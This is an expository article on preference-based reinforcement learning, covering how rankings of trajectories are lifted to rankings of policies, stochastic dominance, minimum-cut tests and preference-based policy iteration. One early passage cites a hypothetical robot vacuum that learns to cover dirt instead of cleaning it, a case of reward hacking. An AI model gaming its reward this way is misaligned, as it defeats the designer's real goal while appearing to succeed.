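# Relational and value-based approaches to preference-based reinforcement learning

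## From comparing behaviours to comparing policies

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, from judgements that one piece of behaviour is better than another. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. Ordinarily, the designer supplies a reward function, a rule that gives the agent a number after each action, and the agent learns to make the total as high as it can. In the preference-based version, a person, whom the literature calls the expert, picks the better of two attempts instead of specifying rewards, and the agent has to work out how to behave from many such choices.

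Preferences are appealing partly because numeric rewards are often hard to justify. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) cites a medical study whose designers scored a patient's death at −60, a figure that could as well have been −600. It also notes that a corner in football is worth more than a throw-in and less than a goal, but that it is hard to say by how much. Poorly chosen rewards can also produce bad behaviour. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera detects no dirt, and so may learn to cover the dirt up.

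According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), two research groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. Its best-known descendant is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to tune large language models. Researchers often use the two names interchangeably, but Kaufmann and colleagues treat human feedback as the broader category because it also includes numerical ratings, corrections and comments in ordinary language.

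The expert compares pieces of behaviour, but the learner must produce a policy, a general rule for acting. Deriving a policy from these comparisons is less straightforward than it may seem.

### A decision process without rewards

Wirth and colleagues describe a task, from work by Kupcsik and colleagues, in which a robot arm learns to hand a bottle to a person who may be sitting, walking or running. The *state* at each moment is the position and speed of the robot's arm and the person's hand. The robot takes an *action*, here a motor command, and a new state follows. The new state is partly random, since the person may reach early or late. Each possible next state has a probability that depends only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means in this field.

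A *Markov decision process without reward* consists of the states, the actions, these transition probabilities, a probability for each starting state and a limit on the number of steps. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used it for a related problem, in which the learner watches an expert perform a task such as driving and tries to recover the reward behind the expert's behaviour. Preference-based reinforcement learning uses the same process and adds a ranking of behaviours.

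A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each situation. A *trajectory*, written τ, is one complete run of states and actions, for example a single handover from first movement to release. Once the policy and the environment are fixed, every trajectory has a definite probability, which one finds by multiplying along the run:

P(τ | π) = μ(s₁) · π(a₁ | s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · p(s₃ | s₂, a₂) · …

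Here μ(s₁) is the probability of starting in state s₁, the π factors come from the policy, and the p factors come from the environment. Suppose the handover always starts in the same state, the robot reaches slowly with probability 0.9, and a slow reach ends in a clean grasp with probability 0.8. The trajectory "slow reach, clean grasp" then has probability 1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the other trajectories share the remaining 0.28. Together, these probabilities form the policy's *trajectory distribution*. Changing the policy changes the π factors but not μ or p, so the learner can make a trajectory more or less likely but usually cannot guarantee it.

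If the policy and the environment were both deterministic, each policy would produce one trajectory from a given start, and comparing two policies would mean comparing two trajectories. When either is stochastic, a policy can produce many different trajectories, and ranking the trajectories may not be enough to rank the policies. Suppose one policy usually hands over the bottle very well but occasionally drops it, while another always hands it over passably. An expert can rank the very good handover above the passable one, and the passable one above the drop, without saying which policy to prefer. Fürnkranz and colleagues observe that the learner needs a preference relation over probability distributions on trajectories.

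To compare policies, ordinary reinforcement learning first reduces each trajectory to a number, its total reward, and then reduces each policy's distribution over those numbers to its average. A learner that has only a ranking of trajectories cannot take the first step without adding something the expert did not supply.

### Better, equal and incomparable

The notation τ ≽ τ′ means that τ is at least as good as τ′. The expert *strictly prefers* τ to τ′, written τ ≻ τ′, if τ ≽ τ′ holds and τ′ ≽ τ does not. The expert is *indifferent* if both hold, meaning the two trajectories are equally good. If neither holds, the trajectories are *incomparable*.

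An expert who can't choose between two trajectories may find them incomparable rather than equally good. A small improvement shows the difference. If two trajectories are equally good and one gets slightly better, the expert should now prefer it. With incomparable trajectories, the expert may still prefer neither after such an improvement. For example, an expert might prefer one drive to another only if it is at least as good on both speed and safety and better on one. If one drive scores 8 for speed and 3 for safety, and another scores 5 for speed and 6 for safety, this expert prefers neither. Raising the first drive's speed to 9 doesn't change that, because the second drive is still safer.

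The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sorts gaps in a person's preferences by how the person could close them. Some can be closed in exactly one way, which the person would find by looking or thinking harder. Others could be closed in several ways, with nothing to determine which. Some may be impossible to close. For example, a person may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. A learning system can rely on repeated or clearer questions to help only when the gap comes from missing knowledge or reflection.

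Practical systems have mostly ignored these distinctions. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) separate incomparability caused by poor data, an ambiguous question or an erratic expert from incomparability caused by a real conflict between objectives. They report that practical systems discard the samples in both cases, and object that an expert's inability to decide is informative because it shows where the objectives conflict. An algorithm by Busa-Fekete and colleagues, described in the 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues, instead scores an incomparable pair as an even chance for each side, which merges incomparability with indifference. The survey's own definitions nearly do the same. It calls two options indifferent when neither is strictly preferred, which would also cover incomparable pairs, although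 it discusses those separately.

A ranking is *transitive* if τ₁ ≽ τ₂ and τ₂ ≽ τ₃ together imply τ₁ ≽ τ₃. A transitive ranking is a *total order* if every pair can be compared and a *partial order* if some pairs may be incomparable. Strictly, a ranking that allows ties between different trajectories is a "preorder" (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025, *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*), but this matters little because one can group tied trajectories and rank the groups. Whether the order is total is more important, because with finitely many trajectories a total order always has a top, whereas a partial order may have several trajectories that nothing beats. The set of unbeaten trajectories is called the *Pareto front*.

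Real answers are also noisy, so Wirth and colleagues treat each comparison as random, with some probability that the expert prefers τ to τ′. Drago, Mussi and Metelli take the ranking as given, without noise, which lets them examine what it implies about policies before considering how to estimate it.

### What the expert compares

An expert can judge individual actions and states as well as whole trajectories. Fürnkranz and colleagues use the example of annotated chess games. A mark after a move, from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move, grades an action in a particular state. A mark on a position, such as "+−" for a decisive advantage to White, grades a state. We can convert grades like these into an *action preference*, that action a is better than action a′ in state s, or a *state preference*, that being in s is better than being in s′. A *trajectory preference* compares two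 complete runs, such as two handovers of the bottle.

Trajectory preferences formally cover the other cases, since a single state and action can be treated as a very short trajectory. But the types of preference divide the work differently between the expert and the learner. Wirth and colleagues consider trajectory comparisons the least demanding for the expert, who only has to judge the outcomes. The learner then has to work out which of the many actions along the way were responsible for the preference. Comparing actions moves that work to the expert, who has to foresee where each action leads.

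### The lifting problem

Wirth and Fürnkranz (2013), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, identified the central difficulty as *lifting*, which means deriving preferences between policies from preferences between trajectories, states or actions. They divided lifting methods into two kinds.

A *relational approach* defines a preference relation directly on policies, without giving any policy a value. Under one such relation, a policy is preferred to its rival if it is at least as likely to reach every level of quality; under another, it is preferred if its trajectories would more often win a direct comparison. A *value-based approach* gives each policy a numerical value, usually the expected utility of its trajectories. A *utility* is a number assigned to a whole trajectory, with higher numbers for better trajectories. The learner then looks for the policy with the highest value.

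The choice between relational and value-based approaches matters whichever algorithm is used. A value-based approach gives each policy a single number, and since any two numbers can be compared and these comparisons are transitive, it puts all policies into one total order. A relation on policies can leave some pairs unranked, and under some definitions it can even be cyclic. But a value-based approach also requires information that the expert did not give. Drago and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that a preference indicates only that one trajectory is better than another, whereas a utility has to encode how much better. They consider this a bias that the numerical approach introduces in exchange for clear notions of optimality.

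One algorithm available in 2013, by Busa-Fekete and colleagues, keeps a pool of candidate policies, runs each one, collects pairwise comparisons of the resulting trajectories, and generates new candidates from the policies that win most often. Another, by Wilson and colleagues, maintains a probability distribution over policies and moves it towards those whose trajectories are close to the preferred ones. Wirth and Fürnkranz classed both as relational. They classed a third, by Akrour and colleagues, as value-based. It fits a utility to the observed preferences and then searches for policies that score well on it, with a bonus for exploring.

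They also classified the algorithm from the 2012 paper by Fürnkranz and colleagues as value-based. It tries out different actions in a sampled state, follows the current policy afterwards, compares the resulting trajectories, and trains a model to rank the actions. This classification is less obvious, because the same paper presents its framework as an alternative to numerical rewards. The distinction between the approaches is also unclear when an algorithm counts wins. Busa-Fekete's relational method does this, and its count is a number too, though one that depends on which rivals are in the pool.

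In 2017 Wirth and colleagues reclassified the algorithms by what they learn. Some learn a policy directly. Some learn a *preference model*, which predicts which of two actions the expert would favour in a given state, and obtain a policy by choosing the action with the most votes. Others learn a utility function and then look for a policy that achieves high utility. For the four algorithms just described, the two classifications correspond as follows.

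| Algorithm | 2013 division | 2017 division |
|---|---|---|
| Busa-Fekete and colleagues | relational | learns a policy |
| Wilson and colleagues | relational | learns a policy |
| Fürnkranz and colleagues | value-based | learns a preference model |
| Akrour and colleagues | value-based | learns a utility function |

In the 2017 scheme, the relational class of 2013 became "learning a policy", and the value-based class split in two. This correspondence held for the algorithms that existed at the time, but it fails for later work such as direct preference optimisation, a method for language models by Rafailov and colleagues. The method adjusts the policy directly from comparisons, without training a separate reward model, so under the 2017 scheme it learns a policy. But it also assumes that a utility underlies the expert's choices, which makes it value-based in the 2013 terms. The 2017 scheme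 is more useful for describing how a system is built, and the 2013 division is more useful for asking what makes one policy better than another.

### Three trajectories and two policies

A small case from Drago, Mussi and Metelli makes the problem concrete. There are three possible trajectories, and the expert ranks them without ties or gaps: τ₁ ≻ τ₂ ≻ τ₃. Two policies, π and π′, produce them with these probabilities:

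| Policy | τ₁ (best) | τ₂ (middle) | τ₃ (worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| π′ | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |

The simplest decision process that fits these figures has one state, one step and three actions. Each action is then a whole trajectory, and all the randomness comes from the policies. In the bottle example, τ₁ might be a smooth handover, τ₂ an awkward one and τ₃ a drop.

The problem here is to decide which policy is better when the expert's ranking is complete, the answers are free of noise, and the probabilities are known exactly. The policy π′ produces the smooth handover eight times in ten, against five in ten for π, but only π′ ever drops the bottle. The ranking places the drop below the awkward handover but does not show how far below.

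## Relational ranking by dominance

A cautious learner could prefer one policy to another only if the preference would hold no matter how much worse a drop is than an awkward handover. Such relations are called *dominance* relations. They differ in what a policy must achieve to count as better.

### Every trajectory against every other

The most demanding version is *strict dominance*. Under Wirth and Fürnkranz's definition, a policy is better than its rival if every trajectory it can produce is at least as good as every trajectory the rival can produce. They consider strict dominance the most natural choice when the policies and the environment are deterministic, since it then compares just two trajectories.

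Strict dominance almost never ranks policies that randomise. Wirth and Fürnkranz point out that if every policy gives every action some probability, however small, no policy dominates any other. All these policies can produce the same trajectories and differ only in how often they produce each one. For example, a robot that hands the bottle over smoothly 99 times in 100 and drops it once does not dominate a robot that succeeds once and drops it 99 times, because the first robot's one drop is worse than the second's one success. By the same definition, neither robot's policy is at least as good as itself, because each can produce both a smooth handover and a drop.

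### Stochastic dominance

*Stochastic dominance* takes the probabilities into account. Suppose the expert's ranking is a total order. Take any trajectory τ as a standard, and ask how likely each policy is to produce something at least as good as τ. The policy π stochastically dominates π′ if

P(at least as good as τ | π) ≥ P(at least as good as τ | π′) for every trajectory τ.

The robot that succeeds 99 times in 100 now dominates the other. It does at least as well as a smooth handover with probability 0.99, compared with 0.01 for the other robot, and both are certain to do at least as well as a drop.

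*Fixing Stochastic Dominance* (Russell) explains the appeal of stochastic dominance with a card game. One gamble wins a scooter if the card is red, and another wins it if the card is a diamond. The red gamble does at least as well whichever card is drawn, so it is at least as good a choice. A third gamble wins the scooter if the card is a club, in which case the red gamble wins nothing. But the club and diamond gambles each have a one-in-four chance of winning, so they are equally good if only the probabilities of outcomes matter. The red gamble is therefore at least as good as the club gamble too. Accepting both steps means accepting stochastic dominance in this kind of case.

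### Better under every compatible utility

In their 2025 paper, Drago and colleagues reach the same relation in a different way. They call a utility *compatible* with a total order if it gives better trajectories higher numbers and equally good trajectories equal numbers. Every total order has infinitely many compatible utilities, and these can rank policies differently. In the handover example, the probabilities of a smooth, awkward and dropped handover are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for π, and 0.8, 0 and 0.2 for π′. Utilities of 4, 2 and 0 are compatible with the expert's ranking, and so are utilities of 4, 2 and −2. With the first set, π has an expected utility of 3 and π′ has 3.2. With the second, π still has 3 but π′ has only 2.8.

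Drago and colleagues therefore say that π dominates π′ if π's expected utility is at least as high as that of π′ under every compatible utility. A short calculation reduces this condition, which covers infinitely many utilities, to a finite test.

Number the trajectories from 1 (best) to N (worst). The utility of any trajectory equals the utility of the worst one plus all the gaps between neighbouring trajectories from there up. A policy gains the gap u(n) − u(n+1) exactly when it produces one of the n best trajectories. Let D(n) be the probability that π produces one of the n best, minus the same probability for π′. Writing J for expected utility, we get

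J(π) − J(π′) = [u(1) − u(2)] · D(1) + [u(2) − u(3)] · D(2) + … + [u(N−1) − u(N)] · D(N−1).

A compatible utility can have gaps of any positive size. If no D(n) is negative, π′ cannot have a higher expected utility than π, whatever the gaps. If some D(n) is negative, a utility with a very large gap at that point and tiny gaps elsewhere gives π′ the higher expected utility. So π dominates π′ exactly when every D(n) is zero or more. This condition is the *cumulative-sum test*, which is equivalent to stochastic dominance. The proof by Drago and colleagues uses a utility with only two levels, which is not compatible because it ties trajectories that the expert ranked differently, but adding tiny gaps between the tied trajectories fixes this.

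The running totals for the example are as follows.

| Policy | Smooth | Smooth or awkward | Any outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| π | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| π′ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

Here π trails by 0.3 in the first column and leads by 0.2 in the second, so neither policy dominates. Ranking them requires knowing the relative sizes of the utility gaps. Since J(π) − J(π′) = −0.3 · [u(1) − u(2)] + 0.2 · [u(2) − u(3)], π is better exactly when the gap between an awkward handover and a drop is more than 1.5 times the gap between a smooth handover and an awkward one. This ratio is 1 for the first utility above and 2 for the second, so they rank the policies differently.

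A policy can be more likely than another to meet most of the standards and still fail to dominate it. Drago and colleagues give an example with four trajectories, ranked from best to worst, in which one policy has probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 and the other has 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. The first policy's cumulative probabilities are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, against 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 for the second. Its expected utility is 0.2 higher under the utilities 4, 3, 2 and 1, but 0.4 lower under 10, 9, 8 and 1, which put the worst trajectory far below the rest.

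A dominating policy can therefore never be more likely than the policy it dominates to produce the worst trajectory. This makes dominance very sensitive to rare disasters. If one robot drops the bottle once in a million handovers and another never does, the first cannot dominate the second, no matter how much better its other handovers are.

### When some trajectories are incomparable

When trajectories are only partially ordered, the set of trajectories "at least as good as τ" excludes those that are incomparable with τ as well as those that are worse. To handle this, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2012) adopted a generalisation of dominance that Massey proposed in 1987. A set of trajectories is *increasing* if, whenever it contains a trajectory, it also contains every trajectory at least as good. One policy dominates another if it is at least as likely to produce a trajectory in each increasing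 set of some chosen family. Fürnkranz and colleagues chose the family made up of the empty set, the set of all trajectories and, for each trajectory, the set of trajectories at least as good as it.

They illustrate the rule with four trajectories. A is the worst, D is the best, and B and C lie between them and are incomparable with each other. In the bottle example, A could be a drop, B a quick but rough handover, C a slow but gentle one, and D a quick and gentle one. The first policy produces A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, and the second with probabilities 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1.

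| Standard | Trajectories that meet it | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least as good as A | A, B, C, D | 1 | 1 |
| at least as good as B | B, D | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| at least as good as C | C, D | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| at least as good as D | D | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The first policy is at least as likely to meet every standard, so it dominates.

The 2025 definition by Drago and colleagues also extends to partial orders. A single number would force a ranking between B and C, which are incomparable, so a compatible utility consists of several numbers, and one trajectory is at least as good as another exactly when all its numbers are at least as high. One policy dominates another if, under every compatible utility, its expected utility is at least as high on every number. Drago and colleagues prove that dominance is equivalent to passing the cumulative-sum test in every *linear extension*,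 a total order that keeps the expert's rankings and also ranks the incomparable pairs. The four trajectories have two linear extensions: D, B, C, A and D, C, B, A.

This condition can also be stated in terms of increasing, or *upward-closed*, sets. The n best trajectories in a linear extension always form an upward-closed set, because anything better than a member comes earlier in the list. Conversely, any upward-closed set forms the top of some linear extension that lists its members first and everything else afterwards. So the 2025 definition requires that, for every upward-closed set, π is at least as likely as π′ to land in it, while the 2012 rule requires this for only some of those sets. *Some Theory of Stochastic Dominance* uses the term *set dominance orderings* for relations defined by probability inequalities over a family of sets, and the two rules differ only in the family.

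For the four trajectories, the 2012 rule omits one informative set, {B, C, D}, which contains everything but a drop. In the example above, the first policy also scores higher on that set, 0.9 to 0.6, so the rules agree. They disagree about the following two policies. A *gambling* policy drops the bottle half the time and hands it over perfectly the other half. A *steady* policy produces A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2.

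| Upward-closed set | Gambling | Steady | Checked in 2012? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1 | 1 | yes |
| B, D | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| C, D | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| D | 0.5 | 0.2 | yes |
| B, C, D | 0.5 | 0.8 | no |

Under the 2012 rule, the gambling policy dominates the steady one, although it drops the bottle two and a half times as often. Neither policy dominates under the 2025 rule. The gambling policy's expected utility minus the steady policy's is 0.3 · [u(A) + u(D) − u(B) − u(C)], which can be positive or negative. For example, if a drop has utility 0, the two middling handovers 9 each and a perfect one 10, the steady policy has the higher expected utility, 7.4 versus 5.

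Russell gives a case with the same structure, in which a writer wants a café with good coffee and a calm atmosphere. One café offers both with probability 2/3 and is otherwise closed, which ruins the day. The other always offers at least one, and offers both with probability 1/3. The unreliable café dominates if one checks only standards set by single outcomes. Russell concludes that a standard need not correspond to a single outcome, since "good coffee or a calm atmosphere" is also a standard. He therefore replaces the restricted rule with one that checks all upward-closed sets.

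Russell shows that, for discrete probabilities, one policy dominates another under the full rule exactly when we can pair their trajectories, respecting the probabilities, so that the first policy's trajectory is at least as good in every pair. The gambling policy doesn't dominate the steady policy because its drops can only be paired with the steady policy's drops. Half of the gambling policy's runs are drops, but only a fifth of the steady policy's are, so 0.3 of the probability can't be paired acceptably.

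Checking only the 2012 rule's sets is equivalent to considering only utilities that add a bonus of zero or more for each standard a trajectory meets. In the bottle case, there is a bonus for being quick, another for being gentle, and possibly a third for being both. Under such a utility, gentleness adds at least as much to a quick handover as it adds to a drop. Some experts may value gentleness this way, but an expert who mainly wants to avoid drops does not, and the ranking cannot show which kind of expert gave it. The 2012 rule therefore adds an assumption about the strength of preferences, but it needs only one check per trajectory. Drago and colleagues call for less demanding notions of dominance that use only a subset of the compatible utilities, and the 2012 rule is already one of these.

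### Testing dominance with a minimum cut

Checking every linear extension soon becomes impractical, because N trajectories can have up to N! of them, which is more than 3.6 million for ten trajectories. Drago and colleagues report having no polynomial-time algorithm for testing dominance on partial orders and conjecture that the problem is computationally hard. Listing the upward-closed sets instead can also be impractical, because N mutually incomparable trajectories have 2ᴺ of them.

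But it is enough to find the worst set, the one on which π trails π′ by the most. If π does not trail there, it does not trail anywhere. A network of pipes turns this search into a standard problem:

1. Draw a source, a sink and one node for each trajectory.
2. If π′ is more likely than π to produce a trajectory, run a pipe from the source to that trajectory, with capacity equal to the difference. If π is more likely, run a pipe of that capacity from the trajectory to the sink.
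3. From each trajectory, run a pipe of unlimited capacity to every better trajectory.

A *cut* divides the nodes into a source side and a sink side, and its capacity is the total capacity of the pipes that run from the source side to the sink side. A cut with finite capacity cannot sever an unlimited pipe, so if a trajectory is on the source side, every better trajectory is too. The trajectories on that side therefore form an upward-closed set. The capacity of the cut equals the total capacity leaving the source, minus the amount by which π trails π′ on that set. The minimum cut thus identifies the set on which π trails π′ the most, and π dominates π′ exactly when no cut has a smaller capacity than the total leaving the source.

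To test whether the gambling policy dominates the steady one, we run pipes of capacity 0.3 from the source to each of B and C, and from each of A and D to the sink. The pipes leaving the source have a total capacity of 0.6, but the flow through B and C can only go up to D, whose pipe to the sink carries at most 0.3. The minimum cut severs that pipe. The gambling policy therefore trails by 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 on {B, C, D}, which agrees with the table.

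Well-known algorithms find minimum cuts by computing maximum flows. Martin Range and Østerdal (2019), in *First-order Dominance*, credit the flow formulation of dominance to Preston and give a running time on the order of N³. They study outcomes scored on several numerical criteria, but the argument above uses only the partial order. The problem is therefore not hard when measured by the number of trajectories, contrary to the conjecture.

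The number of trajectories is a serious obstacle. With S states, A actions and H steps, there can be as many as (SA)ᴴ. Ten states, four actions and twenty steps allow up to about 10³² trajectories, too many even for the simple test on a total order. Dominance is more practical when the expert sorts trajectories into a few grades, because the learner can then estimate how often each policy achieves each grade and compare the policies on grades alone.

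### Dominance between incomparable outcomes

Some philosophers think that stochastic dominance ranks too many gambles when outcomes are incomparable. Their main example, *opaque sweetening*, starts from two incomparable outcomes, A and B, that remain incomparable if either is slightly improved, to A⁺ or B⁺. One gamble gives A if a coin lands heads and B if it lands tails. The other gives B⁺ on heads and A⁺ on tails. The second gamble dominates because it gives A⁺ and B⁺ the same chances that the first gives A and B. Yet the chooser does not prefer B⁺ to A on heads, or A⁺ to B on tails. It may seem odd to require the chooser to prefer a gamble that is certain not to give an outcome they prefer to what the other gamble would have given.

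Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend dominance in such cases. They imagine someone who cannot rank a career in law, which pays better, against a career in poetry, which is more fulfilling. One gamble gives law on heads and poetry on tails. The other gives poetry plus a dollar on heads and law plus a dollar on tails. Both offer the same chance of the fulfilling career, so overall they are equal in fulfilment and the second pays a dollar more. The first gamble is therefore not better overall in any way the person cares about, even though the person never prefers the second one's outcome once the coin has landed.

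They also show what goes wrong if one compares gambles state by state and treats incomparable outcomes as a draw. Suppose that A⁺ is better than A and that B is incomparable with both. Three gambles pay out in three equally likely states:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A⁺ | B | A |
| G₂ | A | A⁺ | B |
| G₃ | B | A | A⁺ |

G₁ beats G₂ in state 1 and draws with it in the other two. G₂ beats G₃ and G₃ beats G₁ in the same way, which makes a cycle. All three gambles offer the same chances of the same outcomes, so they are equally good under stochastic dominance. The cycle does not refute the milder view that a person may decline to prefer the sweetened gamble. The careers example is more persuasive against that view because it explains why the sweetened gamble is better.

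### Policies that dominance leaves unranked

The more common complaint about dominance is that it leaves too many pairs of policies unranked. A policy is *undominated* if no policy with a different trajectory distribution dominates it. Fürnkranz and colleagues and Drago and colleagues both define an optimal policy as an undominated one, so there may be many optimal policies.

Suppose the robot can choose only its grip, not the handover itself. A firm grip gives the probabilities of π, and a light grip gives those of π′. A late grip produces smooth, awkward and dropped handovers with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Its running totals are 0.4 and 0.8, so both other grips dominate it. The robot can also randomise between the firm and light grips. Using the light grip more often raises the chance of both a smooth handover and a drop, so no mixture dominates another, and there are infinitely many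 undominated policies.

Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, argues that dominance can rank many more options than it first appears to. If the value of a choice is only a small part of a total that is already very uncertain, an option with higher expected value can dominate once the rest of the total is included, even if it does not dominate on its own. But this argument requires adding each outcome's value to a background value, so outcomes must already have numerical values. A learner that has only a ranking of handovers cannot use this argument.

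The undominated set shows exactly which policies the ranking rules out. For every policy outside the set, some available policy is better under every compatible utility. In a finite decision process with a totally ordered set of trajectories, every policy inside the set is best under at least one compatible utility, provided the learner may randomise. This follows from a standard result in multi-objective linear optimisation, with the utility gaps as the weights. In the example of the three grips, the ranking rules out the late grip. It leaves open only whether the gap between awkward and dropped is more than 1.5 times the gap between smooth and awkward. If it is more, the firm grip is best; if it is less, the light grip is best; and if the ratio is exactly 1.5, every mixture of the two is equally good. A learner that picked one utility at the outset would have fixed this ratio without asking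 the expert.

More comparisons between single handovers cannot answer it either, because the expert has already ranked all three. A comparison involving chances could answer it. If the expert judges gambles by expected utility, it is enough to ask whether they prefer a guaranteed awkward handover to a 60% chance of a smooth one and a 40% chance of a drop. If so, they should choose the firm grip.

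The robot still has to use some grip before anyone answers, and dominance gives it no reason to choose one undominated policy over another. In larger problems, dominance may rule out very few policies, because a policy cannot dominate another if it has even a slightly higher chance of producing the worst trajectory. Fürnkranz and colleagues show how to obtain a usable ranking of actions despite this. An action is optimal in a state if some undominated policy takes it there. Removing the undominated policies and repeating the procedure on the rest gives the second-best actions, and so on. With only the three grips as policies, the firm and light grips share first place and the late grip comes second.

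## From preferences between actions and states to a policy

Ranking actions using undominated policies requires comparing whole policies first. Many methods instead start from an expert's judgements about single actions or states and build a policy by choosing an action in each state. Whether this works depends on how far ahead the expert was looking when making those judgements.

### Immediate and long-term judgements

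Suppose the robot has to pick up the bottle before handing it over. It can grip the neck, which is quick, or the base, which is slower but leaves the neck free for the person to grasp. An expert prefers the neck grip when judging only the pick-up, but prefers to start from the base grip when judging only the handover. These judgements don't show whether a quick pick-up matters more than an easy handover. The robot could add up numeric rewards for the two steps, but comparisons made in different states have no common scale. Wirth and colleagues use this argument to explain why earlier studies, by Knox and Stone and by Thomaz and Breazeal, found feedback about immediate effects difficult to use. Similarly, immediate judgements about states don't show whether one visit to the best state is worth more than several visits to a slightly worse one.

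If the expert judges each action by everything that follows it, and assumes the best possible behaviour afterwards, the robot can take the top-ranked action in each state. At the last step, this gives the best available ending, and the expert's ranking at each earlier step already accounts for the best choices after it. However, the expert has to know what the best behaviour would be. One way to avoid this is to fix how the robot will behave afterwards and show the expert the resulting runs.

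Long-term state preferences also need a model of where each action leads. If the next state is random, even a model may not be enough, because the lifting problem returns on a small scale at every random step. Wirth and colleagues suggest finding the most preferred next state and making it as likely as possible, but this ignores what happens when that state isn't reached. In the choice between the firm and light grips, it would favour the light grip for its 80% chance of a smooth handover, however bad the drops in the other 20%.

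### Rewriting state preferences

The 2013 survey by Wirth and Fürnkranz and the 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues convert state preferences into comparisons of actions differently. In the 2013 survey, if state s₁ is better than state s₂, every action in s₁ is better than every action in s₂. With three actions in each state, one state preference becomes nine comparisons. In the 2017 survey, only the best action in s₁ has to be better than every action in s₂, which gives three comparisons.

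The difference matters in chess, for example, when White has a winning position but one legal move gives up the win. The 2013 rule would rank that move above the best move in an equal position, and the 2017 rule would not. The 2013 rule makes more sense for immediate judgements, where the expert likes being in s₁ whatever happens next. The 2017 rule suits long-term judgements, but it refers to the best action in s₁, which the learner does not yet know. The learner can infer only that some action in s₁ is better than every action in s₂.

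Judgements of actions cannot replace judgements of states either. Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that an excellent chess move may still leave the player in a poor position, if it was the only way to avoid immediate defeat. A bad move may miss a checkmate but leave the player in a good position.

### Preference-based policy iteration

The 2012 algorithm by Fürnkranz and colleagues, *preference-based policy iteration*, obtains long-term action preferences by following the current policy after each action. It needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state. Beginning with a random policy, it repeats these steps:

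1. Sample a set of states.
2. In each sampled state, try each action and then follow the current policy for the rest of the run. Do this several times, because the outcomes are random. Each simulated run is a *roll-out*.
3. For each pair of actions, compare the trajectories that followed. If a statistical test shows that one action did better, record a preference for it in that state. Otherwise, record nothing.
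4. Train a model on these preferences to rank the actions in any state.
5. Make the model's top-ranked action in each state the new policy, and return to step 1.

The algorithm stops when the policy no longer changes much, or after a set number of rounds.

Step 4 is an example of *label ranking*, the machine-learning task of learning to order a fixed set of labels for each object. Here the objects are states and the labels are actions. Fürnkranz and colleagues train a separate model for each pair of actions. Each model splits one vote between its two actions, and the actions are ranked by their total votes. Suppose that, in some state, the models give a slow reach 0.6 of the vote against a medium reach and 0.9 against a fast one, and give the medium reach 0.7 against the fast one. The totals are then 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 for slow, 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 for medium and 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 for fast, so the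 robot reaches slowly. This method ranks all the actions even in states that the algorithm never sampled. But k actions require k(k − 1)/2 models, so storing them becomes a problem when there are very many actions.

The algorithm has to repeat the steps because each preference depends on the current policy. A good action can look bad if the current policy acts badly in the next state. Suppose the robot chooses which side to approach from and then which side to release the bottle on. The expert likes right–right best, then left–left, and likes mixtures least. The current policy always chooses left. If the state records the side of approach, the algorithm can sample the state after a right approach and learn to release on the right there. In the next round, approaching from the right leads to right–right, which the expert prefers to left–left. If the state does not record the side of approach,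 changing either choice alone gives a mixture, so the robot keeps choosing left–left.

Fürnkranz and colleagues do not establish which trajectory preferences guarantee that local action preferences lead to a globally optimal policy. Their method also has no counterpart to the Bellman equation, which ordinary reinforcement learning uses to calculate a state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. The algorithm therefore has to simulate whole runs to compare two actions.

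### The pendulum and the mountain car

Fürnkranz and colleagues first tested the algorithm on two standard control problems. In the first, a cart must balance a pole by pushing left, pushing right or doing nothing. A policy succeeds if it keeps the pole up for more than 100 seconds. In the second, a car must swing back and forth to gain enough momentum to leave a steep valley, and a policy succeeds if the car gets out in fewer than 75 steps. They also made harder versions with 5, 9 and 17 actions by adding intermediate forces.

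Both problems have numeric rewards, so step 3 compared average total rewards without human judgments. This allowed a direct comparison with an older method by Lagoudakis and Parr, which performs the same roll-outs but learns from a state only if one action is significantly better than all the others. When there are many actions, neighbouring ones have almost the same effect, so one is rarely significantly better than the rest. The table shows the share of sampled states each method could learn from.

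| Task | Actions | Needs one clear best action | Uses any clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | 59% | 74% |
| Pendulum | 5 | 40% | 76% |
| Pendulum | 9 | 27% | 78% |
| Mountain car | 3 | 32% | 45% |
| Mountain car | 5 | 23% | 51% |
| Mountain car | 9 | 15% | 54% |

Nine actions form 36 pairs. On the pendulum, the preference-based method obtained a usable preference for about 20 of these pairs per sampled state, and the older method did so for about two.

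The extra information improved the policies. As the number of actions grew, the older method's highest success rate fell, while the preference-based method's stayed about the same. A third method trained the label ranker only on preferences for a clear best action over the rest. Its success rate also fell, so the improvement came from the comparisons among the other actions, not from the ranker itself.

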